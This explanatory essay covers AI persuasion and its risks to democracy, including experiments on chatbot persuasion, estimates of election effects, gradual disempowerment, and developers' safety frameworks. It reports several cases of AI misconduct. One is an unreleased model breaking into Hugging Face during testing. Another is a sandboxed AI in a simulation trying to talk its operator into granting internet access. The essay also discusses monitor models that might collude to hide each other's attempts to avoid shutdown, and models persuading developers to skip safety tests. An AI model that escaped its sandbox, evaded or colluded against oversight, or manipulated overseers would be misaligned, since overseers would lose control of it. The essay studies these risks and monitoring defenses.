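The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen. The mentions were brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. More mentions didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive, since people whose habits gave it over twice as many chances to argue changed their minds no more than others did.

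The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before much of it would have faded. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the day before the final survey, the hidden version's effect was 0.099, a little over a quarter of the open conversation's.

A company that tried this might also lose customers. People who used the persuasive version were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs and sent about as many messages.

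Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and gave it no special training in persuasion. A company whose chatbot pushed harder might get a larger effect, but someone would be more likely to notice. The company would have few chances to discuss an election directly. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

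### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the ads. No federal rules govern the use of AI in politics, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

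Tadepalli argues that this spending achieved little. Republicans lost badly. A late swing caused by AI advertising should have helped them beat their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. A party can lose even if its advertisements helped, and polls miss for many reasons. An AI-generated advertisement may be cheaper to make, but there is no particular reason to expect it to persuade people better than one made with a camera. The striking laboratory results came from conversations, not advertisements.

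Text messages from chatbots resemble the experiments more closely. Before a Wisconsin court election in 2026, the group Defend Our Courts had a virtual assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 of them replied, or about 1%. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that specialises in such texts, told WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages so far that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Of the people who engaged, 10% to 20% continued for ten or more texts.

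These figures support Simon's argument that attention is the main bottleneck. People also dislike the idea of such outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contact to 3,600 people in the United States and Britain, varying whether it came from a person or an AI and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People judged persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than informative outreach. They also judged AI outreach more harshly than human outreach on both measures, but the use of AI didn't clearly reduce their willingness to take part.

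That disapproval could itself do damage. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about AI changing votes than about people losing trust in governments, parties and news media that use it. If voters on the losing side believe that AI rigged an election, they may refuse to accept the result even if AI changed no one's vote.

### How many votes a conversation is worth

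A rough estimate of what a persuasive chatbot could do to an election multiplies three numbers:

change in support = effect of a conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect left on polling day.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide two of them. They had a chatbot argue that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points. On a broader scale of attitudes to immigration, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 over five weeks, so about 57% of it remained. If a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them reply, the change is

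13 × 0.01 × 0.57 ≈ 0.07 points,

or about 740 people. Even this is generous, because many voters hold firmer views about candidates than about tuition rules.

Better arguments wouldn't change the total much. If each conversation were twice as persuasive and none of the effect faded, the total would be only 0.26 points. If the campaign reached 30% of voters instead of 1%, the total would be about 2.2 points.

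A popular AI assistant already has that much attention, which no campaign could easily buy. Suppose half of all voters used the same assistant, and it produced the 1-point change that Velez and colleagues estimated for hidden persuasion. Overall support would change by half a point and the margin by a full point, which is more than the roughly 0.6 points by which Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020. The estimate is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a small backfire to an effect of nearly 4 points. A presidential race would also probably be harder to influence than views on basic income.

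Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods were much easier to scale. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, and if their chatbots were equally good, much of the effect would cancel out. But a company that secretly adjusted its own assistant would face no rival inside the conversation.

### Whether stronger systems would do better

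Foreign propaganda has been no more effective than domestic campaigning. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. It cites the 2016 Trump campaign, which seemed to be neglecting data but was working with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data. Later research largely debunked the claims about Cambridge Analytica's power, so the example gives little support to worries about persuasion. Testing is a likelier hidden use. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*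 (2026) describes Republican campaigns that tried out advertisements on simulated voters, which a count of AI-generated videos would miss.

A better reply to the sceptics is that the lack of a clear effect on elections in 2026 is only weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't be able to swing elections by 2030. If it won't, the chance of seeing no clear effect in 2026 might be 95%. If it will, the chance might still be 80%, because the systems of 2026 might not have been good enough yet. Seeing no clear effect should then raise this person's estimate that the sceptics are right from 50% to only about 54%.

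Still, the evidence shows that most people don't want to talk about politics with a machine, and better arguments won't remove that obstacle. A more capable system would have to get their attention another way, most likely by being useful. Campaign bots are therefore a smaller long-term concern than the assistants people consult every day.

### Voters who know more

An assistant with that much attention could also make elections work better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The voters with the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions about the measures.

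Ordinary chatbots have become better sources of election information, but they can still leave out candidates, so voters who rely on them may not learn about everyone who is running. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes tests of two chatbots in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. Their error rates had fallen to zero, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

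AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and in one study the effect lasted at least two months. The AI used much the same method as in the voter experiments, presenting many specific facts relevant to what the person had said. Whether this method leaves people better informed depends on the accuracy of the facts and the aims of whoever runs the system.

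AI may help democratic debate most when it isn't arguing for a side. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which a model suggested less hostile wording to Americans who were arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and those conversations went better and left opponents with more respect for each other's right to disagree. In another study, a model read people's private opinions and drafted statements that their whole group might endorse. People preferred these to human-written statements, and the process moved them towards a shared position.

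Agreement isn't always a gain, because a model that drafts the compromise also determines which objections are left out. But participants can read a group statement and reject it, so the model's influence is much easier to check than in a private conversation with each voter.

### Moving a few officials a lot

In a legislature split 51 to 49, one member who changes sides can decide the result, and a minister who signs a regulation may affect millions of people. Someone who wants a particular policy might therefore have more influence through one trusted adviser than through a million text messages. Officials also want advice, so an adviser has little trouble getting their attention. These officials have little time and often decide matters too technical for them to check.

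Much of an adviser's influence lies in assumptions that never reach the official. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100 million now and would prevent £400 million of damage in 40 years. Economists discount future benefits by some percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, the benefit is worth

400 / 1.03^40 ≈ £123 million

today, so the government should build the barrier. At 4% it is worth £83 million, and the government should not. Both rates are defensible, and a busy minister may see only the recommendation. Anthropic's trial with data analysts suggests that even trained people often accept an AI agent's preference on choices of this kind.

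An AI adviser may be able to sway officials against the public interest without misleading them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that serves both their interests and one's own, and show them true evidence that it does. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding such actions. This would mostly be welcome between two private people, but an official decides on behalf of others. An AI could find a tax break that helps a minister's re-election and the AI's owner at everyone else's expense, and persuade the minister to adopt it without saying anything false.

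Democracies guard against bad policies by having officials and courts check one another. Suppose a ministry, a parliamentary committee, a court and a newspaper each have a 50% chance of catching a bad policy. If they judge independently, all four miss it only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). If all four rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots, they could all miss it 50% of the time, even though they are still separate institutions.

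The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an even worse situation, in which AI systems also influence the official's close allies, constituents and sources of news. An official who doubted the advice would then find that everyone she asked agreed with it. The post also expresses doubt that having AI systems debate each other would reliably expose the truth.

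Democracies have survived human advisers and lobbyists with their own agendas, partly because politicians can usually find someone to argue the other side. That protection would fail if policy became so complicated, or moved so fast, that politicians couldn't follow the argument even with a rival adviser's help.

There is much less evidence on officials than on voters. There seem to be no published trials in which serving ministers, legislators or judges made real decisions with an AI adviser that had a hidden leaning. Such trials would be hard to run because there are few officials, their decisions rarely repeat, and nobody could ethically mislead a minister about a real policy. Researchers could more easily study how often officials adopt AI-written drafts unchanged, or whether offices that use different models reach different conclusions, but they would need records that governments usually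 keep confidential.

### When governments need people less

People could also lose influence even if their judgment stays intact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, fight and think for them, and so can't neglect them for long. The need for people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

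If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers' wages and spending, a strike by half of the workers would cost it about 40% of its revenue, so it has good reason to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies came to supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike would cost it only 5%. Governments also depend on soldiers who will obey them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, some troops refused to attack the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed, but automated forces might not refuse such an order.

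Even if elections continue, people could lose the power that makes a government honour the result and gives parties a reason to offer them something worth voting for.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to those that don't, and similar competitive pressure already affects politics. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", yet his campaign used chatbots to text voters. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to slow the process.

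New technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, while AI may do nearly all cognitive work better than people can. Their argument depends heavily on that prediction, because people keep some bargaining power if they remain necessary for even a modest share of important work.

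People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions people would use to resist would be under the same pressures. This makes resistance harder but not hopeless. If most voters had lost their jobs, they would have a very strong motive to vote for redistribution, and they could do so while governments still depended on them.

Retired people are perhaps the best counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Many governments that rely mainly on oil money have remained autocratic. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, so much may depend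 on which laws are in place before AI does most of the work.

Making each company's AI follow instructions perfectly wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because competition could still push all the companies to employ fewer people.

Manipulation damages people's judgment, whereas this process leaves them able to judge but less able to enforce what they decide. Each could make the other worse. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to lose by misleading them, and people with falling incomes would find it harder to pay for good AI advisers of their own. Persuasion could also speed up the process, for example by convincing voters that a law requiring human judges wastes money.

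### Handing over decisions by choice

Voters might also give AI systems power without being deceived. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, presenting it as a way to fight corruption. *Synthetic political actors* (2026) describes a growing range of AI candidates and AI-led political projects, some of which try to contest elections or represent citizens by proxy. Many earlier projects were art or protest, and none shows that voters in general want AI to govern them.

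Voters who would never let AI govern society might still let it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car. The distinction is less clear in government, where setting a tax rate, approving a medicine and scheduling court cases are all tasks. A country that delegated enough of them would have delegated most of governing. Someone who had spent ten years watching AI systems make better decisions than ministers might reasonably vote for each delegation.

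A voter could genuinely consent to giving AI systems the powers of government, and under most definitions nobody would have manipulated her. The danger would be that she couldn't reverse the decision. Voters can remove a bad government after a few years because other people are ready to take over. If no human still knew how to run the tax office or the courts, a later vote to take those powers back might be impossible to carry out.

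## When a capability gap matters and when it does not

An airline pilot is far better at flying than the passengers, and they are safer for it. The pilot wants to land safely too, and air traffic controllers are watching. Many large gaps in skill are harmless like this one, so the size of a gap between an AI system and a person doesn't settle whether the person should worry. The gap is more dangerous if:

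1. The aims of the system, or of its owner, conflict with the person's interests.
2. The gap includes social skill.
3. The system can reach someone whose decision counts.
4. That person can't cheaply check what the system says.
5. No comparably capable party is on the person's side.
6. The decision is hard to reverse.

Steering can't do much harm without a conflict of aims, access to someone whose decision matters, and claims that are hard to check. The other three conditions aren't necessary, but each makes harm more likely or more severe.

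### What harm requires

If a system's aims match a person's interests, its persuasive skill helps her, as a good doctor's does. Even a small, unintended conflict between the two can turn that skill against her, as with a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, doubt that removing the conflict would be enough. They warn that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But people can have little control and still do well, as most young children with loving parents do. Adults usually value control for its own sake, though, so a system that took it away would act against one of their interests even if it made good decisions. The harder problem is finding out whether a conflict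 exists, because people can't easily inspect the aims of a system they don't understand.

A system also has to reach someone who can advance its goal. Campaign chatbots mostly fail at this, since only about 1% of the voters they text reply. But access can be indirect. A minister who never uses AI may read briefings that her staff wrote with it. The person the system needs to reach may also be quite junior, such as a help-desk worker who can reset passwords.

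Checking a claim is worth the trouble when

p × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is misleading, *L* is what the person would lose by acting on it, and *c* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 5%, a possible loss of £20,000 on a pension justifies spending up to £1,000 on checks. A possible loss of £20 on a toaster justifies only £1, or a few minutes of her time. People are therefore right to leave many small decisions unchecked, and a system that took a little from each of a million customers could profit from this.

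A large capability gap can be harmless when the AI system's work is easy to check. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a fairly simple program can check every step, even if no person could have found the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, but being more capable won't help the system get a false step past the checker. No such program exists for checking a claim that a merger will pay off. And if a system changes what someone wants, there may be no claim to check.

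### What makes harm worse

A system can gain influence without social skill, through earned trust alone. Social skill adds a second route, which works even on people who have no reason to trust the system yet. It could also help a system that is already a trusted adviser, for example by helping it notice when a client is getting suspicious and back off.

Reversible decisions can still do harm, because people have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. Someone who overlooks a useless £10 monthly subscription for three years loses £360, even though she could have cancelled at any time. Irreversible decisions are worse because safeguards such as refunds, appeals and elections work after the event, and if nobody can undo the decision, they can at best punish whoever caused it.

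A capable ally helps mainly by making checks cheaper. An ally can fail, so people can come to harm even when they have one.

The conditions hold to very different degrees in four cases:

| Condition | Shopper and sales agent | Voter and chatbot | Minister and trusted AI adviser | Laboratory and its own most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Yes, partly | If its owner favours a side | Possibly, through a hidden leaning | Unknown |
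| Gap in social skill | Likely in text | Likely in text | Not needed | Not needed |
| Access to a decision that counts | Yes | Seldom | Yes, often daily | Yes, constantly |
| Costly to check | Quality more than price | Sometimes | Usually | Increasingly |
| No capable ally | Rarely | Rarely | If all offices use one model | Almost always |
| Hard to reverse | Rarely | Until the next election | Often | Possibly forever |

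The shopper risks many small losses but rarely a disaster. The voter is protected mainly because she rarely discusses politics with a chatbot. The minister's risk depends heavily on whether the adviser's leanings match the public interest, because most of the other conditions could easily be met.

The laboratory is in the most worrying position. None of its other models is as capable as its best one, so it has to check that model with weaker models, copies of the same model, or people. It may also misjudge how much checking the model needs. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could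 do. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to their computing costs. The break-in didn't involve persuasion, but a laboratory that underestimates a model's hacking skill could also underestimate its social skill.

### A weaker AI on the person's side

An ally may not need to be as capable as the persuader. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "warden", a second AI model that reads a conversation as it happens and sends the user private warnings. The warden can't block or change the other model's messages or see its private reasoning, and the user can ignore the warnings.

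In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from an AI. They chose between two job candidates, picked an investment fund, decided which business plan to pitch to a board, and decided how much access to give a coding assistant that was building a website. The AI was honest in two of the decisions, selected at random, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or open up their whole home directory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the persuader, and the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden for some participants.

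People did what the persuader wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, but the difference of 35 percentage points is a fair measure of the warden's effect. The reduction was 45 points for investments, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch, but only 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

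The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. In hiring, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how many advisers are dishonest. If a share *m* of them are, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warden helps on balance when

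35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m),

so *m* has to be above about 20%. That is a lot of dishonest advisers. But a successful manipulation probably costs more than a needless refusal, and some users who heeded a false alarm just offered the coding assistant a safer alternative, such as uploading a single file. If manipulation costs ten times as much, the warden is worth having when *m* is above about 2.4%.

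Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. In one of the 14 scenarios, an AI in a sealed test environment tried to talk its safety operator into giving it unrestricted internet access. The persuader was the most capable of three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the simulated user was the least capable, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

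| Warden | Persuader's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the user) | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

The weak warden gave nearly 90% as much protection as the strong one, though it was no more capable than the user it protected. It probably helped because it had only one job, while the user also had to carry on a conversation and make a decision. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better.

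The persuader's success rate was also 23 points lower when the warden could explain its suspicions than when it could only send a fixed warning of risk. This may partly explain why labelling books as sponsored did so little to protect shoppers from a persuasive chatbot. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for humans.

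These results are good news, but they don't show that a weak warden would work against a far more capable persuader. The gaps between the models were modest, and even the weakest could understand everything the persuader wrote. Many of the warnings concerned fairly obvious tactics, such as guilt, fear and requests for far more access than a website needs. The persuader's standard instructions also didn't mention a warden, so it had little reason to disguise its methods. An adviser that made an honest case for one of two defensible options, as the agent did in Anthropic's trial with data analysts, would give a warden much less to notice. The warden's poor result in hiring, where steering looked most like normal conversation, also suggests that less obvious steering is harder to detect.

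A warden can itself become an unchecked adviser. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. If it were more suspicious of some political views than others, people who trusted it would come to share that leaning.

### When the protector resembles the persuader

A warden can work even when the same company made both it and the persuader. Both models in the main experiment came from Google, and every model in the table's simulations had a warden from its own family. But the researchers gave only the persuader its goal, so the experiments can't show what happens when both models have the same goal or leaning.

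If a company's assistant promoted the company's own products, the company might instruct its warden to ignore those promotions. A rival's warden would not have that instruction, but the rival might want it to raise too many alarms.

A leaning that two models share because of similar training will look normal to both. A second copy of Anthropic's agent, for example, would probably see nothing odd in the first copy's usual choices about the farm data, so it would not report them, even with no intention to mislead.

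The worst case is an AI monitor that deliberately fails to report manipulation. For example, if two AI systems both had the goal of avoiding shutdown, one might not report the other's attempts to persuade an engineer to keep it running. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "colluding with oversight models" among the abilities that could undermine safeguards. Economic theory gives a similar reason for caution, since competing persuaders reliably help a listener only when their goals differ.

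Adding wardens helps only if they miss different kinds of manipulation. In the human experiment, one warden cut the persuader's success rate by a little over half. If a second warden did equally well against the manipulation the first one missed, the rate would fall to about 14%. A copy of the first warden would mostly miss the same cases, leaving the rate near 30%. People who run wardens could measure this overlap by planting known manipulation in test conversations and seeing which wardens catch it. These tests wouldn't reveal a bias that the wardens share with the testers.

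An AI ally also has to resist persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested how far language models could shift one another's opinions and found that recent reasoning models were much better at it than earlier ones. A new training method reduced the shifts by up to 62% without reducing the models' general capabilities. A warden has some protection because it never talks to the persuader, but it has to read the persuader's messages, and a clever persuader could write some of them to influence the warden.

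### Chess at odds

Resources can make up for a lack of skill, as they do in chess when the stronger player starts without a piece. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, giving him a small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew three. Starting without a knight is a much bigger handicap, although a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero built for such games has since beaten grandmasters that way in fast games. In an unhurried game, a grandmaster with an extra queen would almost certainly beat any engine.

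A handicap fits easily into the Elo formula. If the engine's rating is *a*, the human's is *b*, and the missing piece costs the engine *h* rating points, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a + h)/400)).

An engine rated 800 points above its opponent would normally score 0.99. If playing without a piece lowered its effective rating by 600 points, it would score 0.76, and if the reduction were 800 points, the game would be even. The size of this reduction, *h*, depends on the players, because a master with an extra knight rarely loses to another master, while a beginner may lose the extra knight within ten moves.

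The human therefore only has to play well enough to keep the lead, not as well as the engine. Masters who are a piece ahead usually try to exchange the remaining pieces, because a simpler position leaves fewer chances for tricks. People can simplify their dealings with AI systems in a similar way. A buyer can insist on a standard contract, and a ministry can limit an adviser to questions whose answers its staff can check. People also start with large advantages, since they own the money, cast the votes and can go to court. A laboratory can rerun its model thousands of times, test it in invented situations and switch it off.

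The chess analogy fails because an engine that starts without a knight can't persuade its opponent to give up that advantage. People can choose to hand over many of their advantages. For example, a shopper can spend her money, and an engineer can grant a model internet access. A persuader that succeeds even once may have more resources for the next attempt, while a chess player gets the full advantage back at the start of every game. Chess players can also see the whole board and know that their opponent wants to win, whereas a client may not even know that she and her adviser want different things.

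Skill also matters less in most trades, which benefit both sides, than in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Speed and size

People might adapt to even a very large gap if it opened slowly. Courts could develop new rules, and companies could build better wardens. These defences take time, so what matters to someone with an AI ally is how far that ally lags behind the persuader:

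remaining gap = yearly improvement × delay in years.

Suppose that persuaders improve by 100 Elo points a year and protective AI is two years behind. The gap is then 200 points, and persuaders would win about 76% of contests. If persuaders improve by 400 points a year, the same delay leaves a gap of 800 points, and they would win about 99%. Nobody has a valid Elo scale for persuasion, but whatever the exact numbers, the same delay leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. A person without protective AI could be equally far behind in both cases if the slower progress had gone on for longer.

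The size of a capability gap matters more when people can no longer understand what the AI systems protecting them say. A voter can understand a warning that a chatbot has left out an important fact. But if the dispute is about a policy that no human understands, she has to trust either the AI persuading her or the AI protecting her, and it doesn't help her choose if the gap grew slowly. The speed at which the gap grows therefore seems more important for most shoppers and voters in the near future, while its size could eventually matter more for ministers and laboratories.

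OpenAI has proposed limits of both kinds. Its 2025 framework treats AI self-improvement as critical if, for example, a model produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

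OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and useful for comparing models on the same text, but it is a poor measure of a gap between AI and people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models beat people at predicting the next word, though they were plainly worse at most other things. A perplexity limit also wouldn't show whether a model had developed unusually good social skills, since later training can change those skills a great deal.

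### How developers treat manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability. A model would have reached the highest level, Critical, if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion. A tracked capability now had to create a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate misuse. Social engineering remained a small part of a research category on models that act alone for long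 periods.

A gradual decline in people's judgment would be hard to measure, but it could still be irreversible, particularly if it weakened people's ability to notice and correct it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but objected that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He is right that a response from society doesn't replace one from OpenAI, because OpenAI can test a model before its release and the rest of society can't.

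OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September still used it to class the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. The company doesn't seem to have published a full replacement since. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company meets its regulatory obligations, does list harmful manipulation as a key risk. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also names manipulation as a risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI therefore seems to cover manipulation where regulators expect it, but not in the framework it designed for itself.

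By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets thresholds in September 2025, and the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

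Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory. The definition doesn't include a number, so the company must judge what counts as "substantially". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary, likewise criticizes the whole framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind (2026) has at least started measuring the capability, in a study with human participants that tested both how well models manipulate people and how readily they try to.

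Google DeepMind recommends weaker protection against theft for models that cross the manipulation threshold than for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion were similar. Both companies are in effect assuming that people will have capable allies and enough time to correct mistakes, which seems reasonable for shoppers but riskier for ministers. Linch would give manipulation much more weight and considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.

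Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers only misuse by people, and the safeguards it triggers are compulsory only when the company releases a model to outsiders. If a model persuaded its own developers to skip a safety test, that would have to fall under a different threshold, for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight. The definition of that threshold doesn't mention persuasion.
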